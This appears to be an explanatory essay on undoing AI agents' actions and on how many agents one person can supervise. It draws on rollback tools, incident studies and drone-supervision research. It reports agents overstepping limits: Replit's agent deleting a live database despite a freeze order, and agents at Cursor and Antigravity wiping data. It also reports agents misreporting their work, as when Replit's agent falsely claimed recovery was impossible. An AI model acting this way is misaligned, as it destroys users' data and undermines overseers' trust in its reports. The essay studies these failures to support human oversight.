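Compensation doesn't undo every effect of a step, because other people can act on the step before the system offsets it. Cancelling a reservation frees the seat, but doesn't help the traveller who was told an hour earlier that the flight was full.

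Several agent systems borrow this method. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it builds a workflow, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions. POLAR itself works out a recovery sequence before an action runs, so a supervisor can inspect the sequence before approving the action. But POLAR doesn't simulate the complete state after the action, so the sequence may miss a side effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that compensation can fail, as a refund would if the customer had closed the account.

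### Safe states

Recovery takes time, so the machine needs a *safe state*, a condition in which it can wait without making things worse. A spacecraft that detects a serious fault usually switches off whatever it doesn't need, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. Many drones that lose their radio link fly back to where they took off, while others hover or land. An automated car whose driver doesn't respond should reach a *minimal risk condition*, typically by stopping, off the road if possible.

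Stopping an agent is not always safe. A spacecraft braking into orbit will fly past the planet if it shuts down its engine too early. This happened to Japan's Akatsuki probe at Venus in December 2010, when its computer cut the burn short after a propulsion fault. The engine was damaged and might not have completed the burn even without the shutdown. The probe had to wait five years for another chance.

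Moving to a safer place can also do harm if the machine has misjudged the situation. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about six metres.

A software agent needs a safe state as well as a rule about who decides when nobody answers. If it is working on a private copy of the code, it can simply stop. If it has closed the checkout to change the live database, stopping there would keep the shop closed all night. Restoring the previous version and reopening the shop may be safer, but the agent can do this only if someone has prepared and tested the procedure.

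### One task with four kinds of action

Suppose the shop has overcharged 40 customers by £10 each. An agent has to correct the pricing file, change the stored totals, e-mail the customers and pay the refunds. It makes a mistake in the file and misreads the list of customers, treating 200 as overcharged. This produces 160 wrong totals, 160 misleading e-mails and £1,600 in refunds that the shop didn't owe.

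| Action | What the programmer can restore | What she can only compensate for | What she must prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the pricing file | The old text | Sales made at the wrong price | A saved copy, and a separate step for publishing the change |
| Change the database | The old totals | Decisions that staff based on the wrong totals | A record of each old and new value, and a tested backup |
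| Send the e-mails | Nothing after delivery | The false promise, with a correction and an apology | A delay before sending, and a trial message to herself |
| Pay the refunds | Payments not yet released | Money already paid, by asking for it back or accepting the loss | A spending limit, a delay, and a unique number for each refund so that a retry can't pay it twice |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or person responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The pricing file can meet all three if the programmer saved a copy before the edit and hasn't published it. The e-mails stop meeting the third condition as soon as customers read them.

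They sort actions into five classes: R0 (no effect), R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable at a known cost), R3 (hard to recover) and R4 (irreversible). The saved file would be R1 and the e-mails R4. The refunds would be R2 if the shop had agreed beforehand to accept losses of up to £2,000, but R3 if an employee had to ask 160 people for the money back.

The order of the steps also affects how much can be restored. If the agent finishes its work on the file and the database and then waits before sending the e-mails, the programmer may notice 200 changed orders where she expected 40. She can still restore everything at that point, which she couldn't do if the agent had already sent the e-mails.

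Running the compensations in reverse isn't always the best remedy either. If the agent has the correct list and has e-mailed the 40 customers when the payment service fails, strict reversal would mean telling them that they won't get their refunds after all, although the shop owes them the money. It would be better to continue and pay them the next day.

### Undoing a mistake without undoing later work

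The table above doesn't cover the common case in which other people keep working after the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested this case with small files and databases. When someone edited a different paragraph after the agent's edit, restoring the saved file erased that person's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved, changed and current versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

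They found the same problem in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. If a colleague had saved a version after the agent, the usual command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's and kept the agent's. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also erased a row someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that only compared those two states would have counted the recovery as a success.

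Before restoring an order's old total, the programmer could check that the order still contains the total the agent wrote. She would need a record of both totals to do this. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this kind of conditional update restored the right row and did not overwrite later changes.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases by hand to test their own classification tool, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often. Of the 536 agent tools in their draft list, 203 change something. They labelled 31 of these restorable and 115 irreversible, but the labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a selection of 148 with the help of an AI system, his ratings matched 75 and were more severe for 67.

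Sorting actions by reversibility also did little to reduce interruptions. In a replay of 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, the tool would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs. He had been working on it for about nine days. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies that were lost. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, SaaStr says, had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

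The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. He used the rollback anyway, and it worked. His posts appear in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he had recovered the data "manually", but his posts contradict the possible implication that the rollback had failed.

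When Lemkin asked publicly why Replit had lied, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the agent had not had access to the proper internal documentation. If so, the agent had presented a guess as a fact. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted, correctly stated that a rollback also discarded database changes. After a serious error, a supervisor should therefore check the maker's documentation or ask its support staff before believing an agent that says recovery is impossible.

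The deletion was possible because the application used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. Masad announced that Replit would separate the two automatically. According to SaaStr, this would have prevented the deletion, but users still had no reliable way to enforce a freeze on the code.

### What checkpoints restore

A checkpoint is a state that a coding tool saves as the agent works. The details in Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* are less reassuring than its promise that "you never have to worry about losing your work".

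| Part of the project | Does a Replit rollback restore it? |
|---|---|
| Files, installed packages and settings | Yes |
| The agent's conversation | Yes |
| The development database | Only if the user selects it |
| The live database | No, it needs a separate restore |
| Effects on outside services | Not listed; users should consider them before rolling back |

According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users restore the live database separately from the code, and only to a point in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. To get both back to the same moment, they have to restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish the application again. If they forget a step, new code may look for information that the old database doesn't contain.

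These rules also change. In the 2025 quick-start guide, every rollback included database changes, but in *Checkpoints and rollbacks* they are left out by default. A newer version of Replit's *Data recovery* describes restoring the development database together with the code. A supervisor who remembers how rollback worked last year may be wrong about what it does now.

Restoring a live database to an earlier time also erases valid changes made since then. If the agent damages the shop's orders at two o'clock and the programmer discovers this at four, going back to two o'clock removes two hours of genuine orders. She could instead open the old version separately and copy back only the damaged rows. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, describes something similar for previews. The old version opens as a separate branch while the live database keeps running.

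Other tools differ in which changes they can undo. When Anthropic introduced checkpoints in Claude Code in September 2025, they covered Claude's edits to files but not the user's own edits or changes made by commands that Claude ran. They therefore could not restore a file that Claude had deleted with a command. Imbue's *Safe Large Refactors with Snapshots* explains that Git can restore clean files but not the exact environment the agent was working in. Imbue's tool saves the whole filesystem of the agent's machine, which would cover files deleted by a command but not a database or mail server on another machine.

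Restoring an agent's record can cause a new mistake. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent believes from the state of the world, and a rollback can change the agent's beliefs without changing the world. If the agent pays the refunds and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payments, it has no record of them and may pay everyone again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports this danger in several recent systems and notes that recovery software must record which actions have already reached the outside world. The unique number for each refund serves the same purpose.

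Buyers may find it hard to learn about these limits before choosing a product. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how the agent's tools were connected, but only 2 clearly showed how to recover from its actions. Some of the other systems may have recovery methods that their makers didn't describe.

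### Does going back help the agent succeed?

Rollback can also let an agent try again without a person repairing its work. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restores an earlier state but keeps the lessons from the failed attempt, without which the agent may repeat its mistake.

A second language-model call reviews the work when the agent asks for a rollback or after a certain number of steps. If the reviewer lets the agent continue, it also rates how urgently the work needs another look, from 0 to 1:

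steps until the next review = minimum + (1 − urgency) × (maximum − minimum).

If the wait before a review can range from 5 to 25 steps, an urgency of 0.8 leads to a review after 9 steps, and an urgency of 0.1 leads to one after 23. If the reviewer decides to roll back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint from before the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible.

It also has to select which information to keep. Suppose an agent installs the wrong version of a library, writes some code with it and then fails. After the rollback, "this version lacks the function we need" is still true and useful, but "the new code passes its tests" is no longer true because the code is gone. Yu and colleagues therefore keep knowledge about the environment and past attempts, and leave out claims about the agent's current state.

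Their method improved average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three tests of long tasks, in environments where the software could restore the earlier state. They also prove that the best strategy with rollback and memory is at least as good as the best strategy without them. This is almost true by definition, because an agent can always ignore rollback and memory, and it doesn't guarantee that a real agent will choose well. *AgentRewind* (2026) takes a similar approach, but Yu and colleagues note that it relies mainly on the agent to ask for a rollback. That is a weakness if agents overestimate their own success, as Kaddour and colleagues found.

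Agents can also try to correct themselves without going back. Yan and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which a model's own feedback brought modest and inconsistent gains in repairing code, while better feedback from outside, including from people, brought larger ones. In reasoning tasks, self-correction without outside feedback sometimes made answers worse. A failing test or a comment from the programmer is therefore more useful than telling the agent to check its work again.

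The benefit of removing mistakes from the agent's record may also depend on the model. In one experiment that Yan and colleagues cite, planting errors in a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate, except in the tested versions that reasoned at length before answering. Rollback would still be needed to repair the files and databases that such a model had changed.

### Does undo depend on how an action was designed?

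*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into twelve kinds of failure. In 42 incidents, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or get any other effective remedy. In another 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it. Agents were working with high autonomy in 54 of those 60. These numbers don't measure how often agents fail, since journalists are more likely to report a permanent loss than a successful recovery.

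Wang and colleagues conclude that an operation can be undone only if its designers made it preserve whatever is needed to reverse it. One of their examples is Google's Antigravity agent, which deleted an entire drive partition while clearing a project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

The shop's task supports much of this claim. The programmer can restore the totals only if something recorded the old values, and she can cancel a refund only if the payment system holds it for a while. But the operation itself doesn't have to preserve anything. Lemkin recovered his data after a destructive command because the surrounding service had kept a history. That protection works only if the agent can't delete the history too. In another incident in the collection, a Cursor agent deleted a company's live database and all its volume-level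 backups in about nine seconds.

Design also doesn't determine how long an action stays reversible. The pricing file is easy to restore until a colleague edits the same line, and a delayed e-mail is easy to cancel until it goes out. Once the shop has paid the refunds, recovering the money depends partly on whether 160 customers agree to return it.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list, then reported that it could not restore her place. The agent may well have been right, but the gym's staff might have been able to put her back. Such reports can also be mistaken, as when Lemkin's agent said that recovery was impossible.

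Wang and colleagues argue that reversibility therefore depends on what the agent is allowed to do, and that designers can't add it to the interface afterwards. The shop could let the agent prepare refunds and e-mails but not release them, and keep its backups in an account the agent can't reach.

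## How many agents can one person supervise?

If the shop's agent may prepare refunds and e-mails but not release them, each one waits until the programmer has reviewed it. Supervising one agent rarely fills her day, so she may start a second while the first is working, and then a third. Eventually the agents need more attention than she can give. Researchers who studied people directing several robots called the number of robots one person can handle the *fan-out*, and they found a way to estimate it.

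### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how a robot performs when nobody attends to it. A simple robot heading for a target makes good progress until it meets a tree and stops. Averaged over many trips, its performance falls gradually with the time since its last instruction. *Neglect time* is how long the robot can work unattended before its performance drops below the lowest level its supervisor will accept. *Interaction time* is how long the supervisor needs to bring the robot's performance back up, including understanding the problem and deciding what to do.

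Suppose an agent works acceptably for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. Its cycle lasts 24 minutes and takes up a sixth of the supervisor's time, so she can fit in six such agents:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6.

The "+ 1" is the agent she is attending to while the other five work alone.

The formula assumes all the agents are alike. If they differ, she can add up the share of her time each one needs, which Olsen and Goodrich call its attention demand. A risky database change that needs 15 minutes of attention after every 15 minutes of work takes half her time. That leaves room for three ordinary agents instead of five.

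A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. If a robot drives more slowly, its supervisor can ignore it for longer before it reaches the next tree, but it also takes longer to get to its destination. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take up all the time saved.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the formula in races with cash prizes. Groups of eight people each sent 18 simulated robots through a maze to find ten targets. The table gives the average number of robots a person kept moving at once.

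| What the robot did at an obstacle | Dense maze | Sparser maze | Dense maze on a screen too small to show it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounced off and tried again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Planned a way around it | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The number therefore depended on the robot, the difficulty of the maze and the display. It also measured only how many robots were moving, and a robot can move without doing anything useful.

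Olsen and Wood could not time the interactions directly, because most of an interaction is thinking. They calculated its length from the other two quantities and checked whether it stayed the same for different robots with the same controls. It mostly did, but rose when people handled more robots. When the bouncing robots moved at the lowest speed instead of the highest, people kept 4.4 of them moving instead of 1.6, and the calculated length of an interaction was almost 40% greater. Olsen and Wood attributed this to the work of choosing which robot to help next and remembering what it had been doing. A supervisor who times herself with one agent and puts the result into the formula will therefore overestimate how many she can handle.

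Timing an agent that runs alone causes a similar error. Olsen and Wood measured neglect time this way and got much longer times than in actual use, because people using the robots stepped in early when they saw one heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get around an obstacle.

### Waiting time

The basic formula also assumes that the supervisor responds the moment an agent needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a drone spends waiting because its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem:

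fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With 4 minutes of waiting, the earlier example gives 20 ÷ (4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5 agents instead of 6.

Queues form because agents need help at irregular times. Two may need it at the same moment, after an hour in which none did. The supervisor can only clear a backlog in her spare time, and the busier she is, the less she has. If new requests keep arriving at their usual rate, a supervisor who is busy half the time needs 20 minutes to clear a 10-minute backlog. One who is busy 90% of the time needs 100 minutes, and another backlog will probably form before she finishes.

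A standard queueing model shows the effect for agents with random neglect times averaging 20 minutes and random interaction times averaging 4 minutes.

| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for her attention | Agents working unattended at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.7 min | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 min | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 min | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 min | 4.0 |
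| 8 | 93% | 10.4 min | 4.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 16.7 min | 4.9 |

Going from six agents to ten nearly triples the wait and adds less than one working agent. Because the wait depends on the number of agents, a wait measured with one number of agents can't be used to calculate fan-out for another. In the example, five agents produce a 4-minute wait, but the formula gives a fan-out of only 3.5 for that wait. Four agents produce a 2.6-minute wait, for which the formula gives a fan-out of 4.0, matching the actual number of agents. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed much worse. The supervisor in the example passes 70% at about five agents.

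In their own experiment, drones waited mostly because the operator had not realised that they needed anything. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. During two half-hour sessions, unexpected events forced them to change their plans 7 or 13 times. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed their needs, compared with 35 seconds in queues. For example, some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling.

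Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67% in the busier session, depending on the software the operators had. The estimate still fell 36% when the software armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators whose software predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them struggled most, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed help. A dashboard that forecasts a programmer's workload could similarly distract her from agents that need help.

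Everyone supervised exactly four drones, so these reductions were calculated rather than observed, and only three people used each version of the software. The formula is also a rough correction, because it treats every minute that a drone waits as if the operator had spent it on that drone. This is reasonable when she is idle because she hasn't noticed a problem. But while a drone waits in the queue, she is helping another one, and the formula already counts that as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

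### Experiments with missiles, drones and aircraft

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared the largest number of vehicles that people supervised effectively in earlier simulations. The vehicles kept themselves in stable flight in all of these simulations.

| Vehicles | Who chose the route | Who made the mission decisions | Largest number |
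|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot or automatic alerts | Machine proposed it, in the autopilot version | Machine proposed them, in the alert version | 2 |
| Drones in two research programmes | Mostly the machine, with the person's approval | Machine, with approval | 4 |
| Combat drones | Machine, with approval | Person, with the machine's suggestions | 5 |
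| Munitions that search for targets | Machine | Machine, with approval or a chance to veto | 8 |
| Airliners under air traffic control | Machine, unless the person vetoed it | Not part of the task | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Machine | Machine, with approval | 12 |

In a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain, operators supervising missiles only had to redirect them to new targets. Across the studies, operators supervised more vehicles when automation was higher, but the type of vehicle changed too. A missile flies fast and doesn't return, so there is little time to do anything except choose its target. Most of the studies also relied on expert observers to decide whether performance was acceptable, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the degrees of automation after the studies were done. When they calculated the cost of fuel, delays and missed targets for combat drones instead of relying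 on observers, the best number of drones per operator was between two and four, and performance fell significantly beyond about five.

Supervising more agents can also hide poorer judgement. In one of the programmes that settled on four drones, operators got used to accepting the machine's proposals, which were usually correct, and attacked more things that were not targets. During the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system ran in a mode that gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an attack. It shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators did not use the veto, and they had confusing displays and too little training.

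Messages can take up almost as much of a supervisor's attention as the vehicles do. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, Cummings (2004) had 42 Navy personnel redirect simulated Tomahawks while answering questions in a chat window. As the number of missiles increased, their workload rose and their performance fell. They had been told repeatedly that the chat was their least important task, but many answered every question before dealing with an urgent missile. These participants scored somewhat lower overall, although the relationship was modest and Cummings had not planned the comparison.

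The answer also depends on what "supervise" means. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that experienced military operators could monitor the technical health of up to 15 drones but run the missions and cameras of only three. With an earlier design, operators had to compare each reading with a paper list, which took five minutes per drone and was exhausting with even five drones. After the researchers marked each reading as normal, doubtful or faulty and put all the drones on one screen, a check took two minutes and operators spotted most faults within seconds. They were no quicker at finding the cause of a fault, which took 13 minutes on average. Only five operators took part, and they repeated the task with each new design, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

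Interactions between the vehicles add further work. Participants in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* managed three drones fairly easily but had more trouble with more than six. The researchers attributed this mainly to the growing number of interactions between drones. Three drones form 3 pairs, and six form 15. Grouping the drones into teams and giving instructions to the team helped. Coding agents that edit the same program also interfere with each other, so the formula, which assumes independent agents, suits them best when they work on separate parts.

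### Several coding agents at once

Some developers supervise other agents while they wait for one to finish. One Reddit user in Park and colleagues' sample valued good plans because they left time for this.

The formula's result for such a developer depends heavily on what she counts as interaction. Suppose an agent runs for 40 minutes on each job. She needs 5 minutes to write the instruction and 15 to review the result, plus another 5 before each of these steps to remind herself of the job.

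| What she counts | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the instruction | 5 min | 9 |
| Writing and reviewing | 20 min | 3 |
| Writing, reviewing and getting back into the job twice | 30 min | 2.3 |

These times are invented, but 15 minutes is not generous for a review. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers who caught a hidden defect spent almost 11 minutes on a single short function.

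Her output depends much more on the interaction time than on the number of agents. If each job takes 20 minutes of her time, she can finish three jobs an hour once her time is full, however many agents she runs. If a new model does the same job in 10 minutes instead of 40, her fan-out falls from 3 to 1.5, and she still finishes three jobs an hour. Faster agents don't help a fully occupied supervisor unless they also need less of her time, for instance because their work is easier to check. Longer runs help only if they produce more useful work per minute of review.

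She can leave agents waiting more safely than a drone operator can leave drones, which burn fuel while they wait. Finished code can usually sit in its own copy of the project until the next day, so a queue of agents does little harm, apart from the risk that colleagues change the same files in the meantime. The greater danger is that she will skim the code when the queue is long.

Neglect time is also hard to measure for a coding agent. A simulated robot visibly stopped when it met a tree, but a coding agent that misreads the job after 20 minutes may keep working for another 40 and then report success. Its running time is an hour, but its neglect time is 20 minutes, and the supervisor can learn this only by finding the error and tracing it back to when it began.

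Company figures can encourage this confusion. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automatic approval than under the previous default. The interruptions that disappeared were mostly requests for permission, and removing them does not improve the agent's work or change the time needed to review it. Yet if an agent used to need a one-minute answer every 4 minutes, the formula would raise its fan-out from 5 to 37.

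In the same article, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro said he usually ran three or four sessions at once and checked on them when necessary. He also left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. If each change takes an hour to review, the fan-out for the seven-hour run is 7 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 3.3, not counting the time he spent writing instructions. His team gave overnight agents tasks with a score that showed whether the work was improving, and such tasks are easier to leave unattended than most programming.

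In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, an article from the Swedish research institute RISE, one of the institute's directors mentions having seven agent terminals open. His colleague Laurynas Adomaitis replies that this works but that the interface "visualizes nothing", so people can't see what each agent is doing or how the agents relate to one another. Cummings and Mitchell's drones lost most of their time under the same condition. Both articles report how many agents people had running but not how many errors those people missed, so the figures of three, four and seven are not evidence of how many agents anyone can supervise well.

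A team could measure its own limit by adding agents one at a time until overall performance stops rising, a method Olsen and Goodrich proposed for robots. For coding agents, the performance measure should be something like the number of changes still in use a month later without needing repair. Counting changes as soon as they are accepted would reward people for reviewing less.

### Letting agents supervise agents

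A programmer can raise the limit by giving part of the reviewing to another agent, as some developers in Park and colleagues' study did. If a checking agent cuts the programmer's own review from 15 minutes to 5, her interaction time falls from 20 minutes to 10. She could then supervise five agents instead of three and finish six jobs an hour.

More errors get through when the checker makes the same mistakes as the worker. Suppose 20 of 100 finished jobs contain a serious fault, and a checker normally finds 80% of faults, so 4 faulty jobs get through. If half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the worker and every checker share, such as reading "the latest papers" as papers from any recent year, the checker misses those 10 and 2 of the other 10, so 12 faulty jobs get through.

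| Faults that remain | After one checker | After two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| The checkers' misses are unrelated | 4 | 0.8 |
| Half of the faults are invisible to every checker | 12 | 10.4 |

A second checker is very useful if it tends to make different mistakes from the first, but nearly useless if it tends to make the same ones. Agreement between agents is also weak evidence when they share a misunderstanding, because they would agree even if they were wrong.

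Some overlap in missed errors is likely, because language models learn from similar material and a checker that reads the worker's summary starts from the worker's assumptions. Even a person and a machine can miss the same errors, as the testers and the automatic check seem to have done in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. A model may also be a poor judge of finished repairs, as Kaddour and colleagues found.

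The programmer can make shared errors less likely by giving the checker her original instruction instead of the worker's account of it, by using a different model for the checker, and above all by having the checker run tests that she or a colleague wrote. A test with two discount codes fails if the checkout applies the discount twice, even if both agents report that the code is correct. But she can't write a test for a requirement she has forgotten to mention, and she can't expect either agent to supply the requirement.

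Checking can also be too strict. Adomaitis described an experiment in which several agents spent two weeks building a large piece of software. When every step had to pass full validation, the agents got stuck in loops, and they finished only after the researchers allowed imperfect work through. He advised accepting code that is 95% correct and letting the agents fix the rest later. This is sensible if later tests will reveal the remaining errors, but risky if a mistake takes effect before it can be fixed, as when a refund has already gone out.

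The programmer still has to supervise the checker, which she can do by sampling the jobs it passes. In the less favourable case, one checker that raises no false alarms passes 92 of the 100 jobs, and 12 of those are faulty. If she reviews ten of the 92 at random and recognises any fault she sees, she has about a 77% chance of finding at least one faulty job. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take two and a half hours, which she has to subtract from the time the checker saved.

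Adding another operator may sometimes improve performance. Porat and colleagues found that once a single operator had reached the limit of three drones, a team controlling the same number usually did better. The team did not do better when the tasks were similar or the drones covered overlapping areas, because it then had to spend time coordinating.
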